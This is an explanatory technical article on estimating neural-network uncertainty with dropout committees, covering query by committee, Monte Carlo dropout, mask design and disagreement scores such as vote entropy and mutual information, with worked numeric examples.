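# Estimating model uncertainty with dropout committees instead of separately trained networks

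## What committees, dropout and model uncertainty are

A dropout committee estimates how uncertain a neural network's answer is without training a second network. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an answer through layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable weights. Randomly switching off some units leaves a smaller network that still produces an answer, and each random selection leaves a different network. The user runs the same input through several of these smaller networks and compares their answers. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The method combines query by committee, a 1992 technique for choosing which examples to label, with dropout, a training technique from 2012.

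### Confident answers where there are no data

A network that sorts inputs into classes usually ends in a softmax, which converts raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, and people often read the largest as the model's confidence. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) warned against that reading with a sketch of a two-class problem in which all the training data lie in one band of the input range. When the fitted curve is extended far outside that band, it assigns a point there to class 1 with probability 1.

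Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such confidence is normal for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU unit passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. If an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each class score then changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the leading class and the others widens without limit and the softmax pushes the leading class's probability towards 1. This happens in almost every direction, under a condition that trained networks practically always meet, and rescaling the softmax afterwards does not prevent it.

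The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Confident mistakes on images are still easy to find. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet labelled wrongly, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

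Much larger models still have the problem, though the recent measurements are of confidence stated in words, not softmax outputs. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. Across the 87 that survived an audit, its average forecast of success was 0.617, but it solved 9, a rate of 0.103. The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, since a solved conjecture had received a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Confidence scores can therefore be poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the model is right, and still identify the inputs it is most likely to get wrong. Results vary by model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and several scored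 worse than a calibrated-random baseline while two beat the human tester.

The direct way to estimate model uncertainty is to train several networks, called a deep ensemble, and see whether they agree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell describe a recipe for this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Each network starts from its own random weights and trains independently on all the data in its own shuffled order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities, and the recommended default is five networks. The researchers also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, an older way of making members differ, but this made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and random starting weights already supplied enough variety.

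Five networks cost about five times as much to train as one. Training them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total cost. A dropout committee is meant to give the same kind of comparison for the cost of training a single network.

### Query by committee

Committees were first used in machine learning to reduce the number of labels needed. In speech recognition, for instance, recordings are cheap to collect but transcripts require paid human work, so it helps to choose carefully which recordings people transcribe. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed training several models, the committee, on the same labelled data and then requesting a label for the example on which they disagree most.

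The reasoning behind query by committee rests on the version space, the set of all models of a given type that classify every labelled example so far correctly. Each new label eliminates the models that get it wrong. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) illustrates this with a simple model, a threshold between 0 and 1, where points at or above the threshold are positive and points below it are negative. After a few labels, the version space is the gap between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. Labelling a point outside the gap provides no information, because all the remaining thresholds agree on its label. Labelling a point in the middle of the gap eliminates half of the remaining thresholds whichever label it gets, which provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry.

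For most types of model nobody can compute the shape of the version space, let alone find the input that halves it. The committee is a substitute for that calculation. Draw a few models at random from the version space, and look for an input on which they split evenly. In the two-member version that Freund and colleagues analysed, suppose an input divides the version space into fractions F and 1 − F. Two randomly drawn members then disagree with probability 2F(1 − F), and the label is worth, on average,

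H(F) = −F log₂ F − (1 − F) log₂(1 − F) bits.

Both quantities peak at F = ½ and fall to zero at F = 0 and F = 1. At an even split, the members disagree half the time and the label provides one bit of information. At a 95 to 5 split, they disagree less than 10% of the time and the label provides about 0.29 bits. An input on which the members disagree is therefore probably informative.

The gain can be very large. With thresholds, the expected error after n randomly chosen labels shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while twenty queries that each halve the gap narrow it by a factor of about a million. Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for perceptrons, simple linear classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. Write α for the number of labelled examples divided by the number of input dimensions. For large α, the error falls like 1/α with random examples and like e^(−αI) with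 examples chosen by committee, where I is the information gained per query. They derived this with a method from statistical physics that is not a proof. Freund and colleagues later gave a rigorous argument for noise-free labels and nearly uniform inputs. For a closely related problem with exactly uniform inputs, they showed that a query yields more than 0.672 bits on average in any number of dimensions.

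They also found a case in which choosing queries to maximize information gain fails. In this case, two separate thresholds each govern half of the inputs. A learner that always queries the first kind of input can gain a full bit every time and never learn anything about the second threshold, so its error never falls below a fixed level. Query by committee avoids this problem because it screens inputs from the natural stream instead of constructing its own, so it keeps encountering inputs of the second kind on which its members disagree. However, as the members come closer to agreement, they must examine more inputs to find one worth querying.

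These guarantees don't carry over to deep networks. The proofs require every committee member to fit all the labels and to be drawn at random from the version space. Ducoffe and Precioso (2015), in *QBDC*, point out that practitioners stop training early to avoid overfitting, and that a deep network may never classify its whole training set correctly. The exponential result is therefore only a reason to try committees of deep networks. Ducoffe and Precioso add that training several deep networks often takes too much computation to be practical, a problem that dropout is meant to address.

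### Dropout and the networks inside a network

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, attributed overfitting to units that work only in combination with particular other units. Each time they presented a training example, they set each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) to zero with probability 0.5 and updated only the remaining network, so that no unit could depend on particular others being present. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for an ordinary network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropping half of the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it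 to about 110.

The dropout rate p is the probability that a unit is switched off, and a mask is one random pattern of units on and off. In training, each layer's outputs pass through a new mask before reaching the next layer. At prediction time, practitioners usually switch dropout off and use every unit, so with p = 0.5 each unit receives about twice the input it received in training. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) corrects for this by multiplying the outgoing weights by 1 − p. For example, with p = 0.5, a unit with output 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 contributes 2 half of the time during training and 0 otherwise, or 1 on average. At prediction time, the weight is cut to 0.25, so the unit always contributes 1. Dividing the surviving outputs by 1 − p during training and leaving the weights unchanged afterwards has the same effect.

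The full network with rescaled weights is used in place of an average over all possible masks. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax, Hinton and colleagues state that the two match exactly if the average is a geometric mean. In deeper networks the match is approximate, because the average of a non-linear unit's outputs generally differs from its output for the average input. Srivastava and colleagues tested this approximation on MNIST by sampling masks and averaging the resulting predictions. They needed about 50 masks to equal the rescaled network's error rate, and more masks gave only a slight further gain, well within the noise. Rescaling therefore works well for getting one accurate prediction, but that prediction doesn't show how much the masks differed from one another, which is the information a dropout committee needs.

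Each mask defines a network. Switching off a unit removes all of its incoming and outgoing weights, and *Efficient batchwise dropout training using submatrices* (Graham, Reizenstein and Robinson, 2015) shows that the remaining weights form a smaller table cut out of the larger one. A network with n units that dropout can remove therefore contains 2ⁿ overlapping networks. One of the paper's MNIST networks, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, has 2³⁷⁸⁴ possible masks. A thousand passes through the training data use about 60 million of them, so almost none of the possible committee members receives a training step of its own.

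The members of a dropout committee work anyway because they share weights, and each weight has trained alongside many different combinations of the others. When Graham and colleagues used a hundredth as many masks in training, the average test error was 1.04%, against 1.03% with the full number. But sharing weights also makes the members less useful as checks on one another. They have less freedom to differ than networks trained from separate starting weights, and they may all repeat the same mistake.

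### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate two kinds of uncertainty by comparing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land. Uncertainty from chance or noise, as with the coin, is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge, as with the word, is called epistemic. A single softmax output of 50% can result from either kind. Collecting more labels helps reduce epistemic uncertainty but does little about aleatoric uncertainty.

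The usual rule that more data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty is imprecise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when the model has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has two, so the apparent noise came from a missing measurement. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not noise, yet no amount of extra data of the kind the model receives in use can remove it. A single observation obtained in a different way does remove it. Lasting disagreement in a committee therefore does not prove that the labels are noisy.

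Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty measures. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two conflicting models. Its epistemic uncertainty is high if defined by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty altogether. The split is still useful for describing dropout committees, provided that "epistemic" is understood as an interpretation of the disagreement a committee measures.

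### The proposals of 2015

In 2015, three groups arrived at the idea of using dropout to estimate uncertainty from a single network. In *A Committee of One*, a master's thesis at the Norwegian university NTNU, Gammelsæter (2015) used dropout to draw committee members from one network, then used their disagreement to choose which handwritten digits to label. Ducoffe and Precioso, in Nice, did much the same for convolutional networks, the type then standard for images, and described Gammelsæter's work as "simultaneous and independent". Gal and Ghahramani, in Cambridge, came to the idea from Bayesian statistics, in a paper first circulated that June. They argued that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, so the spread of predictions across repeated random passes would measure the model's uncertainty. Their method, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, uses the average of those passes as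 the prediction.

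## Drawing a committee from one trained network

To draw a dropout committee, the user first trains a network with dropout in some of its layers. The user then puts the network in evaluation mode, the setting for making predictions, turns only the dropout layers back on, and runs the same inputs through it T times with T different masks. Each of these stochastic passes gives one committee member's output for every input. In pseudocode, for a pool of N inputs:

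```
train the network with dropout rate p in the chosen layers
put the whole network in evaluation mode
turn the dropout layers, and nothing else, back on

for t = 1 to T:
    for each dropout layer, with n units:
        draw n numbers: 0 with probability p, otherwise 1/(1 - p)
    hold these masks fixed
    for each batch of inputs in the pool:
        run the batch, multiplying each dropout layer's units by its mask
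        store the outputs as P[t, inputs in this batch]

return P, an array of size T x N x number of classes
```

The factor 1/(1 − p) keeps the average input to the next layer unchanged.

Turning on only the dropout layers takes some care, because software libraries usually have a single switch between training and evaluation modes. Training mode turns on dropout but also changes batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each feature to a standard mean and spread. In training mode, batch normalisation calculates the mean and spread from the current batch, the inputs processed together. In evaluation mode, it uses fixed values saved from training. Leaving it in training mode makes the output for an image depend on the other images in the batch, which adds to the committee's disagreement. Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, therefore kept these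 layers in evaluation mode when they sampled masks for brain tumour scans. Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015), in *Bayesian SegNet*, also used fixed values, and got better results when they calculated them with dropout off than with it on.

The user should keep every output instead of only a running average, because some disagreement scores require each member's probabilities, and scores for groups of inputs also require a record of which member produced each output. Storage is rarely a problem. With 100 members, 50,000 inputs and ten classes, there are 50 million numbers to store, or about 200 megabytes. The prediction can be the average of the passes or come from a separate pass with dropout off. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, a 2026 paper, used a separate pass for a medical image classifier and 30 stochastic passes only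 to measure the spread, so the random masks could not change the predicted answer.

### One mask for the whole pool or one for each input

The pseudocode uses batchwise dropout, which gives all inputs the same mask. Gal and Ghahramani's original MC dropout used independent dropout, which draws a new mask for every input. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) does the same. To switch to independent dropout, the user moves the mask-drawing step inside the loop over batches and draws a separate row of numbers for each input.

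Batchwise and independent masks both give T random draws from the same distribution for any single input, so the expected spread is the same. They differ when the user compares outputs across inputs. With a batchwise mask, member 7 is one fixed network that classifies the whole pool. With independent masks, the seventh outputs for two images come from different networks, so each image's spread is still meaningful, but matching the two images' outputs by member number is not.

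Matching outputs matters for joint scores, which measure how informative several labels would be together. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, estimate the probability of a combination of labels y₁, …, yₙ by multiplying each member's probabilities and then averaging over the members:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ Pₜ(y₁) × … × Pₜ(yₙ).

Suppose the pool contains two copies of one photograph, and half of the members are certain that it shows a cat while the other half are certain that it shows a dog. With batchwise masks, the only combinations are cat–cat and dog–dog, each with probability ½, so the two labels together are worth one bit. This is correct because the second label adds nothing to the first. With independent masks and many passes, cat–dog and dog–cat also appear, and all four combinations have probability of about ¼. The pair then seems to be worth two bits, so a user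 would get the same photograph labeled twice.

Kirsch and colleagues kept their masks consistent for this reason, and also to remove a source of noise from comparisons between inputs. Consistent masks don't prevent every duplicate, though. The 2025 paper *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* shows an example in which the same joint score selects one location twice because label noise there hides the overlap.

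The drawback of batchwise masks is that one odd member affects the whole pool. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) notes that some masks work poorly, such as those that switch off a very large number of units. If one member of a committee of three has lost the units that separate fours from nines, it will disagree with the others on most of the fours in the pool, and those fours will all rise in the ranking because of a single bad mask. Independent masks spread bad draws across the inputs at random. A larger batchwise committee also reduces the effect, because an odd member among 100 has only a hundredth of the votes.

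When Kirsch and colleagues scored inputs one at a time, they let the masks vary because the extra noise usually improved the choice of examples. They don't test why, but they mention earlier work that deliberately used few passes so that noisy scores would break up groups of similar examples. Independent masks are therefore adequate when the user needs only the spread of predictions for each input, but joint scores require batchwise masks and enough committee members to limit the effect of a bad one.

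A batchwise committee can fail if a member's mask changes from one batch to the next. Training code for batchwise dropout draws a new mask for each batch, and a pool usually fills many batches, so the user has to save each member's mask or reset the random number generator to that member's starting value, called a seed, before every batch. The seed must depend only on the member. Wong and colleagues calculated theirs by adding a master seed, 1,000 times the patient's number, and the number of the pass. Anyone can reproduce their results, but the fifth pass, for example, uses a different mask for each patient. That suited their purpose of mapping uncertainty within each patient's scan.

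### Training with batchwise or independent masks

The choice of mask during training matters much less. Graham and colleagues cut the number of training masks a hundredfold by switching from independent to batchwise dropout, with almost no change in MNIST error. They trained 12 networks with each kind, and test errors ranged from 0.92% to 1.1% with batchwise masks and from 0.98% to 1.08% with independent ones. The averages differed by 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a deep convolutional network had an average error of 7.70% with batchwise masks and 7.63% with independent ones. Batchwise training was also faster, since the computer can skip the switched-off units.

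Graham and colleagues then limited training to a short list of masks, repeated in a cycle. With a single mask, half the hidden units never trained, and the error was higher than for a network half the size because the untrained weights added noise at test time. The network had 3,000 hidden units, so with fewer than about 13 masks, at least one unit was probably off in every mask. With 13 to 50 masks, every unit probably trained, but some pairs of units in neighbouring layers were never on together, so the weight between them never trained. Beyond a few hundred masks, adding more made little difference.

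These experiments measured the full network's accuracy with dropout off. They suggest that a user can train with whichever kind of dropout is convenient, but they don't test the quality of the committee. Graham and colleagues mention making predictions with dropout on, for instance on successive frames of a video, but only as an idea for later work.

### Masks for convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge or a colour, and produces a map of where that pattern occurs, known as a channel. Dropout can therefore remove single locations from a channel or the whole channel. Graham and colleagues give the example of a layer with 32 filters and 12 × 12 locations, processing 100 images at once. The possible masks include:

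| Mask shape (images × channels × height × width) | Random decisions | Effect on each filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 32 × 12 × 12 | 460,800 | On at some locations and off at others, with a new pattern for each image |
| 100 × 32 × 1 × 1 | 3,200 | On or off across a whole image, with a new draw for each image |
| 1 × 32 × 1 × 1 | 32 | On or off everywhere, in all images |

Only the last shape gives a committee of fixed functions that each switch whole filters on or off. PyTorch's built-in channel dropout draws a separate pattern for each image, as in the second row.

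Graham and colleagues explain the effect with the example of a filter that detects red and an image of a red truck. Suppose p = 0.5 and the truck covers 20 of the 144 locations. If dropout decides separately at each location, the chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million, so nearly every member still detects red and loses only some detail about where it is. With a channel mask, half of the members lose the filter's output entirely and have to classify the truck from other features.

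Dropping single locations may therefore produce members that are too similar to disagree. *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout* (2019) gives this as part of the reason deep ensembles predict better than dropout committees, and proposes dropping patches, channels or entire layers to make members more diverse. Dropping an entire layer is possible only if the network has skip connections, which carry information past the layer. Ducoffe and Precioso also switched whole filters on and off, and suggested that this may be one reason their committee did better than Gammelsæter's. The two projects differed in several other ways, including the type of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masks.

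The case for channel masks is that they make the committee's members more diverse. The Bayesian argument for MC dropout doesn't require them. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) derives a version that makes a separate random decision for every filter at every location.

### Which layers get dropout

Gal and Ghahramani's theory calls for dropout throughout the network, and in their convolutional version they applied it after every convolution. The usual method, which makes predictions with the full network and rescaled weights, then performed poorly. Averaging several passes with dropout left on solved the problem. A user who puts dropout after convolutions should therefore check the full network's accuracy before using its predictions.

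Dropout everywhere can also interfere with training. Kendall and colleagues compared six placements in a network that labels each pixel of a street scene. Four encoder blocks compress the image, then four decoder blocks expand it. They measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions using 50 passes. Without dropout, the overlap was 46.4%. Dropout after all eight blocks raised it to 54.0% but made the network fit its training data less well. The best placement, after the four central blocks, reached 55.8%. The researchers suggest that early layers detect edges and corners, which any good model would detect in a similar way, while deeper layers represent shapes and context, where models can reasonably differ.

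The ranking of placements depends on the measure. Using dropout only before the final classifier gave an overlap of just 46.8% but labelled the most pixels correctly, 84.2% against 81.6% for the central placement. The uncertainty maps looked similar across the placements that the researchers compared by eye, so the experiment is more informative about accuracy than about uncertainty.

Many users put dropout only in the last layer, which *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) attributes to the computation that repeated passes require. The computer can then run the earlier layers once and repeat only the last. However, all the members then receive the same features and differ only in how they combine them. If the earlier layers fail to detect something important in an unfamiliar image, no member can use it. In transformers, the networks behind most language models, dropout can also be applied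 to different components. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) varied dropout in separate components of 19 transformers.

### The rate and the number of members

At a dropout rate of zero, all members are identical, and at a very high rate, none of them is accurate. Published rates between these extremes vary widely. Ducoffe and Precioso used 0.5, as did Kirsch and colleagues. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.1 or 0.2 for networks with 1,024 units in each hidden layer, and 0.05 or 0.005 for networks with 50. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* reports that, in a search over many settings, accuracy peaked at rates between 0.08 and 0.18. The most accurate rate does not necessarily produce the most useful disagreement among members. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence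 Closures* (2025) notes that each layer may need its own rate and that there is no firm rule for choosing it, so users have to tune it on held-out data.

Raising the dropout rate doesn't always increase disagreement within the committee, because training can compensate. Gal and Ghahramani trained one type of network at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The lower rate gave a smaller spread early in training, but by the end the two spreads were almost indistinguishable.

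Larger committees detect a split more reliably. Suppose a tenth of all possible members would disagree with the rest on some input. Three randomly drawn members then all agree 73% of the time, so a committee of three usually misses the split. Twenty members all agree about 12% of the time, and forty about 1.5% of the time.

In practice, a few dozen members are usually enough. Kendall and colleagues found that averaging about six members gave better accuracy than the full network, and that accuracy stopped improving after about 40. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 members to draw smooth graphs but got a reasonable estimate of the average and spread from ten. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200, and using 50 or 500 instead did not significantly change its results. Ducoffe and Precioso used only three, which makes their scores very coarse because almost every input has either no dissenting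 vote or one.

Similarity among members is a weakness of committees that share weights, and adding members doesn't reduce it. *Dropout Strikes Back* (2020) addresses this by measuring which units behave alike and sampling masks that keep a diverse set of them. The method gave good uncertainty estimates even with few passes, and it required no change to the network or its training.

A simpler refinement is to make all the members the same size. If each of 2,000 units switches off independently with probability 0.5, the number switched off averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)) ≈ 22. Graham and colleagues instead switched off exactly np units, here 1,000, chosen at random. Each unit still has a 50% chance of being off, and the chance that two particular units are both off falls only from 0.25 to 0.24987. They did this for efficiency, but it also prevents any member from losing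 far too many units. With independent switching, such losses are rare in large layers and more common with channel masks, which involve fewer random choices. In a layer with 32 filters and p = 0.5, about one mask in 40 leaves ten filters or fewer.

### Networks trained without dropout

Everything so far assumes that the network was trained with dropout. Without dropout in training, units may depend on particular other units being present, and a random mask can make a committee member inaccurate even on the training examples. That member's disagreement with the others may then reflect damage to the network instead of gaps in the data.

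Ducoffe and Precioso trained their full network without dropout and then repaired each member by retraining its last layer. They drew a batchwise mask, froze all the earlier weights, and trained the last layer on the labelled examples. This takes little compute because the earlier layers don't change. In their MNIST network, the last layer connected at most 100 units to ten classes, so each member had at most about 1,000 weights to retrain. Each member's mask must stay fixed, because a last layer fitted to one set of surviving units would not suit another. The user must save a separate last layer for every member. Retraining also brings the members closer to fitting the labels collected so far, as query by committee requires.

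Ducoffe and Precioso also tried training the full network with dropout. After the committee had selected just under 30% of the training set, the average test error over five runs was 1.53% with dropout and 1.10% without it. The small network started with only 2,000 labelled images, and with dropout it learned too little at first to choose useful examples. This comparison tested dropout in training the full network, so it doesn't show how much the last-layer repair contributed.

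More recent work uses separate last layers without masks. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) attaches several last layers to one shared pretrained network and trains them with a term that pushes their predictions apart. These members ran faster than the other methods compared, including MC dropout and deep ensembles. But the members all use the same features, as they do when dropout is only in the last layer.

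Other researchers add dropout to a finished network without retraining it. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, call this injected dropout and study it in regression, where the network predicts a number. They found that the range of usable dropout rates is narrow. Predictions deteriorate quickly at high rates, while at low rates the committee members differ so little that their spread is far smaller than the actual errors. For a convolutional network that counts people in crowds, they had to keep the rate between 0.001 and 0.01.

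Their remedy is to use a low rate and multiply the variance of the members' predictions by a constant C. They calculate it on held-out examples with known answers, as the average ratio of squared error to variance:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

where yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the committee's average prediction and σᵢ² the variance of the members' predictions. If the squared errors are typically 100 times the variance, C is about 100. The constant matters for anyone who wants error bars of the right width, but it doesn't change which inputs have the most disagreement, because it multiplies every variance equally. On eight small datasets, networks with injected dropout were on average more accurate than networks trained with dropout, mainly because dropout prevented such small networks from fitting the data. In crowd counting, the rescaled error bars were often still poorly calibrated, and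 the researchers had to adjust C again.

Classifiers can be just as sensitive. In *Rate-In*, Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) added dropout to a pretrained image classifier and averaged 30 passes. A constant dropout rate of 10% reduced accuracy from 68% to 31% on kidney-cell images and from 97% to 91% on blood-cell images. Their method instead adjusts the rate separately for each layer and each input. It estimates how much information dropout removes from a layer's output, then raises or lowers the rate until that loss reaches a chosen target. With a target of 10% information loss, accuracy on the kidney-cell images was 64%.

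The 10% target and the 10% constant rate may not switch off the same number of units, so some of the improvement may come from dropping fewer units. The main comparison also includes no constant rate below 5% for these classifiers, although Ledda and colleagues needed much lower rates for crowd counting. Finding the rates took up to 0.7 seconds per image for classification and up to 90 seconds for three-dimensional scans. Because the rates depend on the input, the members are no longer fixed functions that can classify a whole pool.

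A high dropout rate does not always reduce accuracy much. Wong and colleagues added channel dropout at a rate of 0.2 to a pretrained network that outlines brain tumours, and tested it on 126 patients. The overlap with the true outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.01. Wong and colleagues interpret the spread in predictions as sensitivity to losing some of the network's channels. They don't describe the added dropout as sampling from a Bayesian posterior, because the network was trained without it.

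## Turning the passes into a disagreement score

The stochastic passes produce T sets of class probabilities for every input, one per pass. For a single image, plotting them can be enough to show how much the passes disagree. Gal and Ghahramani trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, with dropout at a rate of 0.5 before its last fully connected layer. They took a handwritten 1, rotated it through 12 positions, and ran 100 passes on each image. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7.

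On the first image, the raw scores for class 1 were well separated from the other classes' scores, so the passes agreed. On the images labelled 5, the ranges of the raw scores overlapped. The softmax output for such an image can be close to 1 in one pass and anywhere between 0 and 1 in others. Someone who saw only one high output would accept the 5. Gal and Ghahramani argue that when the passes disagree this much, a person should label the image instead. They chose a single digit for the demonstration, so it shows that high softmax outputs and disagreement can occur together, but not how often they do.

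Nobody can inspect 50,000 such plots, so the user needs a formula that reduces the passes to one number per input. Write pₜ(c) for the probability that member t gives to class c, and p̄(c) for the average over members:

p̄(c) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c).

The average should be taken over the probabilities, not the raw scores that enter the softmax. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that averaging raw scores changes the resulting confidence.

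To compare the formulas, suppose four members classify two inputs as cat or dog. On input A, all four members give (0.5, 0.5), perhaps because the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell. On input B, two members give (0.95, 0.05) and two give (0.05, 0.95). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both inputs, but the members disagree only on B.

### Counting votes

The simplest scores use only each member's top class, which counts as its vote. Write v(c) for the number of votes for class c. Ducoffe and Precioso scored each image by the number of votes against the majority:

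T − max v(c).

Dividing this number by T gives the variation ratio, the fraction of members that disagree with the most popular class. Neither score depends on how the dissenting votes are distributed. Vote entropy does:

−Σ꜀ (v(c)/T) ln(v(c)/T),

where a class without votes contributes zero. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) lists it among the prominent measures of committee disagreement. Suppose ten members split 6–4 on one image and 6–1–1–1–1 on another. Both images have four votes against the majority, but the vote entropy is 0.673 for the first and 1.228 for the second. These values are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats.

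Vote counts are very coarse in small committees. With three members, the number of votes against the majority can only be 0, 1 or 2, and a 2 requires three different answers, which is impossible with two classes. Vote entropy also takes only three values in these situations: 0, 0.637 and 1.099. If the members split on 5% of a pool of 10,000 images, 9,500 images tie at zero and most of the other 500 tie at one. Ducoffe and Precioso used three members to pick the 200 highest-scoring images from a random subset. With so few possible scores, much of the selection can depend on the order in which the software lists tied images. Twenty members allow 11 different scores in a two-class problem, but every image with a unanimous vote still ties at zero.

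Votes also discard each member's confidence, and discarding it can be useful. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A classifier with enough training always predicts heads and is wrong 45% of the time. A committee of such classifiers votes unanimously, so its vote entropy is zero, which is correct because further training can't improve the predictions.

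But a trivial difference in probability can also change a vote. If two members give (0.51, 0.49) and two give (0.49, 0.51), vote entropy is at its two-class maximum of 0.693 although the four predictions are almost identical. Vote entropy also misses large differences when the members vote for the same class, so it is zero if two members give that class 0.55 and two give it 0.95. Input A lies exactly on the boundary, so its vote scores depend on how the software breaks ties.

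### Scoring the average prediction

Predictive entropy avoids voting by measuring how evenly the average prediction spreads over the classes:

H(p̄) = −Σ꜀ p̄(c) ln p̄(c).

For both A and B, the predictive entropy is −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats, the highest possible value for two classes. Predictive entropy reflects every source of uncertainty, so it is as high when the members all give the same undecided answer as when they contradict one another.

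"Variation ratio" can also refer to a score of this kind. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) defines it as 1 − max p̄(c), the total probability that the average prediction gives to all classes except the top one. Another version draws a random label from each pass's probabilities and counts those labels instead of the top classes. With many passes, it approaches the same value. For the biased coin, counting top classes gives 0, while using the probabilities gives 0.45. Results for "variation ratio" are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same definition.

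### Subtracting the members' own uncertainty

The mutual information score, also known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), starts from predictive entropy and subtracts the average entropy of the individual members:

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ).

The subtracted term measures how undecided the members are on their own. Whatever remains comes from differences between them.

For input A, each member's entropy is 0.693, so the average is also 0.693 and

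I = 0.693 − 0.693 = 0.

For input B, a member that gives (0.95, 0.05) has entropy

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.0487 + 0.1498 = 0.1985.

A member that gives (0.05, 0.95) has the same entropy, because the order of the classes doesn't matter. The average is therefore 0.1985, and

I = 0.6931 − 0.1985 = 0.4946,

or about 0.495 nats. Of the 0.693 nats of total uncertainty on B, about 0.199 comes from the members' own indecision and 0.495 from disagreement.

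The average KL divergence from the mean prediction looks like a different score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the score averages it over the members:

(1/T) Σₜ Σ꜀ pₜ(c) ln(pₜ(c)/p̄(c)).

On input A, every member equals the mean and the score is 0. On input B, each member contributes 0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5) = 0.6098 − 0.1151, or about 0.495 again. The two forms match exactly for every input because the logarithm splits into ln pₜ(c) − ln p̄(c). Averaging the first part over members gives minus their average entropy, and averaging the second gives the entropy of the mean. *Active Learning for Probability Estimation using Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Melville, Yang and colleagues, 2005) gives both forms as definitions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence of a set of predictions.

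The scores for the two inputs are:

| Score | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against the majority | 0 if ties go to the first class | 2 |
| Variation ratio, from votes | 0 if ties go to the first class | 0.5 |
| Vote entropy | 0 if ties go to the first class | 0.693 |
| Variation ratio, from probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information, or average KL from the mean | 0 | 0.495 |
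| Standard deviation of the class probability | 0 | 0.45 |

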